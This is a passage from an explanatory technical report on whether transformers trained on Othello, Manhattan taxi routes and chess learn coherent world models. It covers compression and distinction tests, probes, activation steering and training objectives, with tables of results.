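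Cao and colleagues themselves inserted the illegal moves into legal games for these detection tests, usually replacing a move that the network rated as likely. Since the network gives illegal moves very little probability, a detector could succeed by registering that a move is improbable rather than that it breaks the rules. The legal moves used for comparison don't rule this out, because in random games every legal move is about equally likely and none is unexpected. Championship games would be a better test, since they contain many legal but unexpected moves.

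## Manhattan taxi routes: what the outputs imply about the map

Probes and edits look for the state inside a network, but researchers can also check whether the network's outputs are all consistent with one correct set of states and rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed two such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks almost always predicted a legal turn, but the street map that the team reconstructed from their routes contained many streets that do not exist.

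### Why the next move is not enough

The tests apply to any task that is a *deterministic finite automaton*, a system with a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens, a starting state, and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and token. An illegal token leads to a reject state that the system can never leave, and a sequence is valid if it never reaches that state. The modulo-3 counter and Othello are both automata of this kind, though Othello has far more states.

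According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, if an automaton has no duplicate states, then for any two of its states, at least one continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. That continuation may be very long, so the usual test, which checks only the next token, is misleading.

Vafa and colleagues show this with a simplified version of Connect 4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs, until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A model could ignore the game so far and always give each column a probability of 1/7. Each column can hold from 0 to n discs, so there are (n + 1)⁷ possible boards, and n⁷ of them have no full column. If n is 1,000, then (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of the boards have no full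 column. Any move is legal on those boards, so the model is right more than 99 per cent of the time with no information about the board.

Two boards can be identical except that the first column holds three discs on one and five on the other. The shortest sequence of moves that is legal on only one of them is 996 consecutive discs into the first column, which fit on the first board but not on the second. A test of the next move would almost never reveal that a model had confused the two.

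Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every valid sequence. But a model can predict legal next tokens almost perfectly on average and still have a structure far from the true one.

### Compression and distinction

The two tests compare longer continuations. Let s₁ and s₂ be two sequences that lead to the true states q₁ and q₂. Write L_W(q) for all the continuations that are valid from state q in the true world W, and L_m(s) for all those that the model m accepts after sequence s. The true *boundary* B_W(q₁, q₂) contains the continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, each cut off at the token that first makes the difference. The model's boundary B_m(s₁, s₂) is the same thing for the continuations that the model accepts. Then

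boundary recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

boundary precision = |B_m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m(s₁, s₂)|

The vertical bars give the number of members in a set, ∩ means "in both", and the backslash means "in the first but not the second". Recall is the share of real differences that the model also makes, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

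The *distinction* test compares two different states and reports both precision and recall. The *compression* test compares two sequences that lead to the same state, so there are no real differences to find and recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model treats the two sequences alike and 0 if it makes even one distinction between them.

A board with two columns, A and B, that each hold two discs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model follows a single heuristic: never drop a third consecutive disc into the same column. This heuristic never forbids a legal move, but it allows many illegal ones.

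The distinction test here compares the openings "A" and "B". After "A", column A has room for one more disc and column B for two. After "B", column A has room for two and column B for one. The true boundary is BB, ABB and BAB, which are legal after "A" and illegal after "B". The model accepts BB after "A" but rejects it after "B", because that would be three in a row. It accepts ABB and BAB after both openings, so it finds only one of the three true differences and its recall is 1/3. The only distinction it makes is correct, so its precision is 1.

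The compression test compares "AB" and "BA", which both leave one disc in each column. The continuation BB is illegal after both, but the model rejects it after "AB" and accepts it after "BA", so its compression score for this pair is 0.

Compression and recall both need to be tested because a model that accepts every move on every board treats all sequences alike, so it would pass all the compression tests but have a recall of 0.

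A transformer's softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so if any nonzero probability counted as acceptance, the model would accept every continuation. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a continuation as accepted only if each of its tokens has a probability above a threshold, ε, which is 0.01 in their main results. They also can't list every continuation, so for the compression test they sample 30 complete ones from the model after the first sequence and check whether the model also accepts those 30 after the second.

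This makes compression a strict test. If the continuations average 50 tokens, each pair involves 1,500 comparisons. Disagreements on about one token in 2,200 would then fail half of all pairs, assuming the disagreements are independent. A pair fails even if the only disagreement is over a token with a probability of 0.011 after one sequence and 0.009 after the other.

### Three kinds of route

Vafa and colleagues took pickup and dropoff points from New York's public taxi records and matched them to a street graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street is labeled with one of eight compass directions, and no two streets leave the same intersection in the same direction. A route consists of an origin, a destination, a list of directions such as N or SE, and an end token. The state is the current intersection and the destination, which makes about 21 million combinations.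 The networks received no coordinates or map.

The records don't contain the route that each taxi took, so the team generated routes in three ways:

- **Shortest paths** are the shortest routes between real pickup and dropoff points. There were 2.9 million of them (120 million tokens), and the network had 89.3 million parameters.
- **Noisy shortest paths** are shortest routes after a random delay has lengthened each street, as traffic might. There were 31 million (1.7 billion tokens), and the network had 1.5 billion parameters.
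- **Random walks** start at a random intersection and take random legal turns, for a total length chosen between 3 and 100. There were 91 million (4.7 billion tokens), and the network again had 1.5 billion parameters.

Given a new origin and destination, all three networks produced a valid route 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

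| Network | Next move legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores for legal moves are rounded, and no network was perfect. The probe was linear and read the last layer.

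The three trained networks score similarly on the two older measures but differ sharply on the new tests. Both shortest-path networks do badly on all of the new tests. The random-walk network tells different states apart almost perfectly, but it treats identical states differently in half of the cases. So the first of the four claims, that the state can be read out, can hold for a network even when the third fails.

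The kind of route a network trains on seems to matter more than its size or the amount of training. The noisy-shortest-path network had the lowest compression score, even though it was as large as the random-walk network and trained for longer. It processed about 8.4 billion tokens in five passes through its data, against 4.7 billion in the random-walk network's single pass.

The shortest-path networks fail partly because the tests count every legal route as valid. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would have low recall. A low score therefore shows that the network's outputs don't match the street map, but not that the network learned the routes it was given poorly.

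The random-walk network has no such excuse. The two routes in each compression pair have the same length, end at the same intersection and share a destination. In random-walk data, those facts fix the probability of every possible next turn, so an ideal predictor would get a perfect score at any threshold. A score of 0.50 is therefore a real shortfall, but its size depends heavily on ε. These are the random-walk network's results from a separate, smaller run:

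| ε | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the network accepts so many illegal moves that it barely distinguishes between states, which is why recall drops sharply. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network's world model is incoherent at every threshold. That seems right for the two shortest-path networks, whose recall never exceeds 0.34 in this comparison, but it is harsh for the random-walk network at ε = 0.0001, where all three scores are fairly high.

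The score also depends on the length of the continuations. The random-walk network scores 100 per cent when the compression test covers only the next token, and falls to 50 per cent only with full continuations. So the network allows the same turns right after the two routes meet, but the turns it allows differ later in the ride.

More training helps too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained new networks on the random walks for six passes through the data, because performance was still improving after one. With ordinary next-token training, compression was 0.65. It rose to 0.71 when the network was also trained to predict its next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. The original random-walk network was probably undertrained, but even the better of the two new networks treated equal states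 differently in more than a quarter of cases.

### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested the original synthetic and championship Othello networks. To find equal states, they simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that occurred in at least two of them.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
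| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

This is good evidence for the third claim about the synthetic network, and it fits with the board representation that probes and edits revealed. The evidence mostly covers early positions, because two random games rarely reach the same board later on. The network could also score highly despite its occasional illegal moves. Their combined probability per turn averages well below the 1 per cent threshold, so the test would usually have ignored them.

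The championship network's score of zero is harder to interpret. Good players avoid many legal moves, so we should expect low recall from a network that imitates them. Even an ideal predictor might fail the compression test, because although the board determines which moves are legal, the earlier moves are evidence of how strong the players are, which affects what they are likely to play next. Openings from random games also look little like tournament play. The result shows that the network's outputs don't follow the rules of Othello alone, but nobody had trained the network to follow only the rules. It doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of the board, and the earlier nonlinear probe had read about nine squares in ten correctly from its activations.

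The paper also reports low compression scores for large language models on seating puzzles that they could mostly solve.

### Detours

An incoherent map might not matter if the routes are good. To find out whether it does, Vafa and colleagues interfered with the networks' driving. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen move with another legal one. A random detour used any legal move, and an adversarial detour used the legal move that the network considered least likely. They always left a way to reach the destination in under 100 moves. Vafa and colleagues report these shares of valid routes:

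| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
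| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path network completed 69 per cent of routes in the 1 per cent column, which is worse than it looks. Its validation routes average about 39 moves, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, roughly 0.99³⁹, or 68 per cent, of routes would have no detour. A single detour was apparently enough to make the network fail on most of the routes that had one.

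News coverage did not clearly distinguish between the networks. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1 per cent of the streets cuts accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. The experiment left every street open and replaced some of the networks' moves, and the 67 per cent figure matches the result for the network trained on shortest paths. The random-walk network's accuracy hardly fell until the experimenters were overriding most of its moves.

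The shortest-path networks were trained only on taxis following their best routes, so every detour put them in an unfamiliar situation. A driver with a street map would have planned a new route. The networks' failure is therefore evidence against their having a usable map, but it doesn't show whether they have no map or one they can use only on familiar routes. The random-walk network, in contrast, was trained on routes that included occasional strange turns.

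Othello shows the same pattern. The championship network completed 66 per cent of games legally with random detours on 1 per cent of moves, and 5 per cent of games with detours on 10 per cent of moves. The synthetic network stayed at 96 per cent or above at every detour rate. The championship network's perfect score without detours is probably uninformative, because a network that always plays its top choice from the same starting position produces the same game each time. On new games, its top choice was illegal about 5 per cent of the time, which would put an illegal move in nearly every full game.

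Vafa and colleagues take the agreement between their test scores and the networks' performance under detours as a sign that the tests measure something useful. Of their three taxi networks, the one trained on random walks is clearly the best on both. The link looks weaker in the experiments by Teoh and colleagues. One of their comparison networks, trained to predict several tokens ahead, scored only 0.32 on compression, half the ordinary network's score. Yet with random detours on 75 per cent of moves, it completed 87 per cent of its routes, against 85 per cent for the ordinary network.

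### Drawing the implied map

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied, to make the inconsistencies visible. They had each network generate a route for 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. Many of these trips were unlike the training routes, and the share of valid routes fell to between 65 and 80 per cent, with the random-walk network scoring highest.

The drawing procedure starts with the real intersections in their true locations and no streets. It follows each route from its origin and adds the real street for every legal move. When a move is illegal, it adds an invented street from the current intersection, in the direction the network gave, to whichever nearby intersection makes the most later moves valid. An invented street can be at most half a mile long (a mile in some versions), and an intersection can have only one street in each direction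 and a limited number in all.

The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and long streets that could only exist as flyovers above other streets. Even under the loosest limits, 1,323 of the 6,400 routes did not fit the map. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa compares this to getting one map of Manhattan when you turn right and a completely different one when you turn left.

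A reconstructed map can exaggerate a network's errors, because each illegal move can add a false street. The random-walk network's 6,400 routes contained about 1.6 million moves, and some 1,280 of the routes were invalid. If each invalid route had a single illegal move, that would be about one move in 1,200. As a control, the team took routes that followed the true map and gave one street the wrong direction in 20 per cent of them, to match the network's share of invalid routes. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, which suggests that a few random errors alone would not produce the network's strange map.

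But the control imitates only one kind of error. After the wrong label, the rest of the route still follows the real streets from the taxi's real position. A network could instead have a perfect map but represent the taxi as three blocks from where it is. It would then choose a turn that is legal at the mistaken position but illegal at the true one, and its next turns may also fit the mistaken position. The drawing procedure uses only the true position, so it adds a false street to somewhere from which those later turns work. A network that has a perfect map but misplaces the taxi can therefore produce the same tangle of false streets as one with a bad map.

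Compression has the same limitation. It compares sets of outputs, so a failure shows that the network continued two equivalent routes differently, and the score measures how often this happens. The cause could be a faulty map, a lost position, or a probability that fell just below ε. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas raise this objection in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They reran the test, got nearly the same compression scores (0.10, 0.05 and 0.52), and looked for the cause inside the random-walk network.

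## Manhattan taxi routes: the map found inside the same model

The random-walk network has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. If it contains a street map, its activations should vary consistently with the taxi's position, and changing the part that varies with position should change where the taxi goes. In September 2026 Beckmann and colleagues reported evidence of both. They argue that the network has an accurate map and makes illegal turns because it sometimes loses track of the taxi's position.

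### Reading the position and changing it

Their method of reading the position is simpler than a trained probe. For each intersection v, they collected activation vectors from many rides at the moments when the taxi was there and took the average, c_v. Subtracting the overall average, c̄, leaves whatever is particular to that intersection:

u_v = c_v − c̄

This vector is the intersection's *difference-of-means* direction. They read the position from a new activation vector by picking the intersection whose average was closest. This procedure fits no weights, so it has much less capacity than a probe to learn the task on its own.

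At layer 18 it gave the right intersection 99.7 per cent of the time on new rides, compared with 98.1 per cent for a trained linear probe. It was also accurate across almost all intersections. Of the 4,497 that came up in a further set of rides, it identified 99.6 per cent correctly at least 90 per cent of the time, and the worst 78 per cent of the time.

To find out whether the network uses this information, Beckmann and colleagues tried an edit that they call teleportation. Suppose the destination is one block north of intersection X and one block east of intersection T. A taxi at X should go north. When it arrives there, the experimenter changes the activations at layer 11 to

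h′ = h − 1.5 u_X + 1.5 u_T

and leaves the input alone. If the network works from this position, the taxi should now go east. It made the move that was right for T in 93 per cent of 200 such scenes. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of scenes when the added direction belonged to a random intersection.

The team also ran the test on all 24,877 suitable scenes. They found that 94.0 per cent of the intersections passed in more than half of their scenes, and 99.3 per cent passed at least once. The second figure is less informative because, with about six scenes per intersection, even an edit that worked 8 per cent of the time would succeed at least once for roughly 39 per cent of intersections.

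So the network represents the taxi's position and uses it. Teleportation does not show that the network also represents where the streets lead, because a list of the legal moves at T and the rough direction of the destination would be enough to pick the right move.

### Do the streets connect?

The legal moves are easy to read from the network's activations. Beckmann and colleagues took each intersection's average activations at layer 31, converted them into token probabilities using the network's own final step, and counted every move with a probability above 1 per cent as legal. This gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections. They used two tests to find out whether the network also represents which intersection each move leads to.

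In the steering test, the researchers gave the network a very short ride and replaced most of its activations with averages, so that the activations were not tied to a particular route. They then added one intersection's direction, fed in a move, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

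In the probing test, the researchers trained eight linear probes on the model's activations during ordinary rides. Each probe predicted which intersection the taxi would reach if it moved in one of the eight compass directions. They trained the probes on three-quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest, including on moves the taxi did not take. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time, against 0.03 per cent with shuffled answers.

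The steering test looks more convincing than the probing test, because the network itself has to produce the next intersection, whereas a fitted probe may compute part of the answer. But the two tests don't always agree. On a smaller network trained on the same random walks, the probes were right 81.9 per cent of the time, while the steering test put the correct intersection in the top five for only 39.7 per cent of streets. When the team retrained that smaller network, the steering score fell late in training as the probing score rose. They suspect that the steering test is too artificial, since it supplies one earlier position and the network normally uses many. They therefore treat a high steering score as good evidence that a network represents the streets, and a low score as only weak evidence that it doesn't. The large network does well on both tests, so the evidence that it represents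 streets is good, though not as strong as the evidence that it represents intersections.

On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing position information from all earlier points in the ride cut the accuracy with which the current position could be read from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Sparing only the last six points kept accuracy at 91.7 per cent. Erasing the same number of random dimensions had no effect, and erasing the record of past moves instead had little. So the network carries a running position forward, like the version of the modulo-3 counter that keeps a running count, rather than adding up all the moves since the start.

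### A compass for the destination

A taxi could obey every street sign and still never arrive. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate representation of the direction to the destination, which they call the goal compass. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 bins according to the destination's bearing, θ_b, and averaged the activations in each bin after removing what was particular to the intersection. From these averages, μ_b, they built two axes:

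v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b  and  v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

An activation vector's position along the two axes gives an angle. On new rides, this angle differed from the true bearing by a median of 18.1 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for guessing.

The researchers then fixed the compass at a chosen bearing and let the taxi make up to 12 legal moves. The taxi ended up a median of 18.1 degrees off course, though the street layout would have allowed an error of about one degree, so the compass did steer the taxi, but imprecisely. Removing the compass plane had a clearer effect. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 per cent, while at least 99.5 per cent of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane left the share at 94 per cent.

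Although the network was trained only on random walks, it can be made to generate fairly direct rides. Its rides were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest path, but shifting the activations along a single direction at layer 16 reduced this to 1.26 times. Slightly fewer rides then ended at the destination.

### How an accurate map produces illegal turns

The network has 1,600 dimensions for 4,516 intersection directions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. It packs them more tightly than it has to, with 90 per cent of their variation in 244 dimensions. This is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, or many features in a small subspace, so that they overlap and interfere. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 48 degrees.

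A little geometry shows why overlap is risky. Scale every direction to length 1. Let w be the strength of the position signal, which is the component of the activations along the true intersection's direction after subtracting the overall average. Let r be everything that remains. A wrong intersection L, whose direction u_L makes an angle θ with the true one, then has a reading of

w cos θ + r·u_L

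The true intersection's own reading is w, so L overtakes it if

r·u_L > w(1 − cos θ)

For a typical nearest neighbour, cos θ is about 0.67. If w is 450, which is normal for this network, the remaining activity has to contribute about 149 before the neighbour overtakes. If w drops to 244, a contribution of 81 is enough, and a contribution of 150 would let a much less similar direction, with a cosine of 0.38, overtake.

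Beckmann and colleagues call the remaining activity noise, although it has some structure. They found that it grows as a ride gets longer. The position signal is weaker when the destination is far away, when the route so far has been unlikely, and when many other intersections have similar directions. Swapping a nearby destination for a distant one, with the route unchanged, weakened the signal in 87 per cent of cases. They don't know what purpose this serves.

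Training rides typically start 9 moves from their destination, but the trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map had a median distance of 32. On such trips, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent in training. Of the illegal moves, 57 per cent happened at these points.

The team also caused the errors deliberately. At 400 moments late in rides, when the reading was correct, they pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection that was already partly active. At the strongest setting, the network's top move became illegal in 48 per cent of cases, and every one of those moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. A random push made the top move illegal in 12 per cent of cases. This is what we would expect if the network had a good map but had lost track of its position.

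### Why most slips do no harm

When the most active intersection is the wrong one, the next move is usually still legal. For example, if the taxi is at a corner with exits to the north and east, and the most active intersection is a different corner with the same two exits, the same moves are legal at both. The network then computes its next position partly from several earlier positions, most of which are still correct, so the error often disappears.

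The arrangement of the directions makes this kind of confusion more likely than others. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups with identical legal moves. They found that 91 per cent of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's, a pattern they call affordance packing. In harmless slips, the wrong intersection typically had all the same legal moves as the true one, while in slips that led to an illegal move it typically shared about a third of them.

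Training records from the smaller network suggest how the grouping arises. After 3,000 steps, the network had exactly the right legal moves for 98 per cent of intersections, but only 22 per cent of intersections met the 90 per cent standard for reading the position. By step 300,000, 99.6 per cent did. The network had apparently first learned to group intersections with the same exits, then to tell the intersections in each group apart. A similar bias towards legal next moves counts against a network in other experiments, discussed with planetary orbits, but here it is compatible with an accurate map and limits the damage from errors.

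Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the state of the activations just before each one:

| Kind of failure | Activations just before the illegal move | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | Very weak position signal; the most active intersection is unrelated to the true one | 28.7% |
| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection with a fairly similar direction is most active | 24.7% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection is most active, but wrong ones still promote an illegal move | 23.9% |
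| Giving up | A signal to stop is active late in the ride, with a lot of noise | 16.2% |
| Bad luck | Illegal moves had a total probability below 0.001, and the random draw picked one | 6.0% |
| Unclassified | | 0.5% |

The tiny unclassified share is weaker evidence than it looks. A failure counts as a silent slip if the illegal move would be legal at any of the 13 most active intersections other than the true one. In these cases a randomly chosen intersection allows the move 32 per cent of the time, so 13 random ones would almost always include one that does.

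Repairs are better evidence. Clearing the noise from the position dimensions at layer 18 cut the probability of illegal moves by 90 per cent in silent slips, 80 per cent in fatal slips, 74 per cent in the giving-up cases and 63 per cent in full corruption. The team repeated the repairs on rides with detours, where random edits of the same size cut it by at most 9 per cent.

### The dispute over the compression test

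Vafa and colleagues interpreted the random-walk network's low compression score as a failure to recognise that two histories had led to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the compression test. In all 146 pairs, the activations at the end of both histories gave the correct intersection.

They argue that the problem starts later, during the continuation. To test this, they fixed two 12-move histories at each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 for destinations 1 to 4 moves away and 0.167 for those 61 to 99 moves away, while illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Longer continuations contain more tokens that could differ, so some decline in the score was inevitable. But distance clearly matters apart from length, because the score fell from 0.700 for destinations 31 to 45 moves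 away to 0.167 for those 61 to 99 moves away, even though the continuations were about equally long (medians of 83 and 85 moves).

Illegal moves can't be the whole explanation, though, because the test measures agreement between two histories. If both left the network in exactly the same internal state, it would give each continuation the same probability after either one, even if that continuation were illegal. Very early in training, the smaller network scored 0.404 on compression even though only 1.8 per cent of its rides stayed on real streets. A pair fails only if the two histories lead to different probabilities later on, which can happen because attention still has access to the earlier part of each ride. It can happen even when the same intersection is read from the activations at the end of both histories, since that reading shows only which intersection fits best and ignores everything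 else in the activations.

Vafa and colleagues found that the network does not treat equal states alike over a whole ride, so the third of the four claims fails. But this failure is not evidence of false streets.

A comparison between networks raises another problem for Beckmann and colleagues' explanation. In this comparison, a slip is a move after which a wrong intersection is the most active. The detours are adversarial and occur on up to 75 per cent of moves.

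| Network trained on random walks | Slips | Detour rides completed | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.52% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Small | 0.56% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| Small, with next-latent prediction | 0.24% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

The small network slips about a third as often as the large one and handles detours much better, yet its compression score is the same. If slips caused most compression failures, its score should be higher.

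The table also shows that the apparent gain from longer training depends on the length of the trips tested. Teoh and colleagues trained the small networks for longer and reported compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71. They tested only trips of up to 50 moves, because they didn't want planning problems to look like faults in the map. On the original test, which allows trips of up to 100 moves, the small networks score barely better than the large one.

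### What correcting the position leaves unexplained

As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the taxi's true intersection to the large network's activations at layer 11 after every move. The share of map-drawing rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the share of detour rides completed rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

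The reminder prevented about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. Some of the remaining failures may still be position errors, because the reminder has a fixed strength and doesn't remove the noise. Other failures don't involve illegal moves. In a larger run of the detour test, for example, the network stopped in the wrong place on 10.7 per cent of rides. The compression result is also hard to interpret, because the reminder adds the same direction to both rides in a pair, which would probably make them more alike whatever caused the failure.

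Losing track of the position is a well-supported cause of illegal turns, but it explains at most part of the compression score, because nearly a third of the pairs still fail when the experimenter supplies the correct position at every step.

No short formula describes Manhattan's streets, so a general rule for this task can only be a complete list of streets and a reliable way to apply it anywhere. The large network seems to have most of the list, but it applies the list less reliably on long rides when the destination is still far away.

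### The shortest-path networks do have poor maps

None of this rescues the two networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to them, choosing the best layer for each:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
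| Next intersection found by street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Exact set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The row for legal moves is a slightly unfair test of networks that imitate shortest paths, but the other map measures are fair, and all of them are low. The compass still works nearly as well as it does in the random-walk network. These networks have learned which way to head without learning much about individual intersections, which fits their collapse after a single detour.

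In the original paper, a probe found the current intersection 91 per cent of the time in the same network. The 12.7 per cent is much lower partly because it measures something different. The 91 per cent is an average over moments in rides, while the 12.7 per cent is the share of intersections that pass a threshold. If every intersection were identified correctly 89 per cent of the time, the average would be 89 per cent, but no intersection would pass.

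The method used to read the position matters more. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues got 92.3 per cent average accuracy with a trained probe and 53.9 per cent with difference-of-means directions. A trained probe can find the combination of activations that best separates the intersections, even if other information, such as the destination, affects the activations much more. The difference of means works only if the position stands out without such a search. The position can therefore be read from the shortest-path network, but only by a method trained to find it.

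The probe's directions were also worse for editing. Teleportation worked in 20.5 per cent of scenes with them, compared with 35.5 per cent with difference-of-means directions, so the most readable direction did not have the most influence on the network's moves.

### Training a network to keep a better map

The type of ride matters most, but researchers have also tried changing what the network has to predict. Ordinary training doesn't require it to gather everything about the present situation in one place, because attention can look up earlier tokens again. The next-latent prediction of Teoh and colleagues adds such a requirement. A small extra network, g, receives the final-layer vector h_t and the next token x_(t+1), and has to predict the next final-layer vector:

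ĥ_(t+1) = g(h_t, x_(t+1))

Training penalises differences between this prediction and the actual vector, and between the token probabilities that the two vectors produce. The extra network has no access to earlier tokens, so h_t has to contain whatever will matter later. After training, the transformer can run without the extra network.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and next-vector predictions are both exact, h_t is a *belief state*, meaning the probabilities an ideal observer would give to each hidden state after the evidence so far. A taxi's moves leave no doubt about where it is, so here h_t would only have to identify the intersection, the destination and anything else that affects the rest of the ride, such as the number of moves so far. Exact next-token predictions alone would make the outputs perfect, but adding exact next-vector predictions ensures that h_t itself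 holds this information.

In practice the predictions are not exact, and the gains are mixed. In tests by Teoh and colleagues, next-latent prediction raised the share of valid rides under heavy random detours from 85 to 95 per cent. *Multi-token prediction*, which trains a network to predict several future tokens at once, also reached 95 per cent, but its compression score of 0.64 was no better than that of ordinary training. Beckmann and colleagues used a probing test and found that streets were better connected inside the next-latent network, at 94.8 per cent against 81.9 for ordinary training. This improvement is as expected, because the streets determine which intersection follows each move. But the next-latent network did worse on the steering test, where the correct intersection was in the top five for 17.5 per cent of streets, against 39.7 for ordinary training.

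Multi-token prediction risks teaching a model links that don't exist. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five places. The training routes are A to C to E and B to D to E, and no route goes from A to D. A network that predicts two steps ahead has to learn that E comes two steps after A, and it also learns that C and D both lead to E. Strengthening either the real link from A to C or the nonexistent link from A to D therefore makes the two-step prediction more accurate. In the paper's small linear model, training strengthened both.

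Their remedy pulls each long-range prediction towards the activations that the network has when it reaches the same point by the real route, and also towards the vector for the correct token. They tested it on Manhattan's shortest paths, with these results:

| Training | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
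| Next token | 0.926 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| Eight tokens | 0.964 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| Eight tokens with the remedy | 0.967 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

The position became easier to read, but the outputs matched the street map barely better than before. Compression improved by only about twice the margin of error, and distinction precision fell. All three networks still score far below the 0.5 reached with ordinary training on random walks.

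Better training rides may therefore help more than a better training objective. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on rides that are still far from their destination after many moves. This would also test their explanation. If it is right, a network trained on many such rides should keep a stronger position signal in those conditions and make fewer illegal turns.

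## Chess: a correct board beside an illegal move

A network can store the legal turns at each of Manhattan's few thousand intersections, but chess has far too many positions to store the legal moves for each one. To predict legal moves, a network has to combine facts about several squares, such as which piece stands on the starting square, whether anything blocks its path, and whether the move would leave the player's own king under attack. The state of a game consists of where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has moved, since a king that has moved can't castle (make a special joint move with a rook).

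### Reading and editing a chess board

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games. Their notation gives only the starting and ending squares of each move, so "f1b5" moves whatever piece is on f1 to b5. This lets them test the network without a probe. Given a game followed by "f1", the network has to predict where that piece goes next, which is hard without some record of what the piece is and what blocks its path.

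The team tested the network on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into unseen games. After training on all 200,000 games, the network chose a legal ending square 97.7 per cent of the time for the piece the player moved, and 91.9 per cent of the time for another movable piece. In a second version, the team added the letter for the piece type to 15 per cent of the training moves, so that they could add "N" after a game to ask for the square of a knight. This network gave the square of a movable piece of the right type at least 99.6 per cent of the time.

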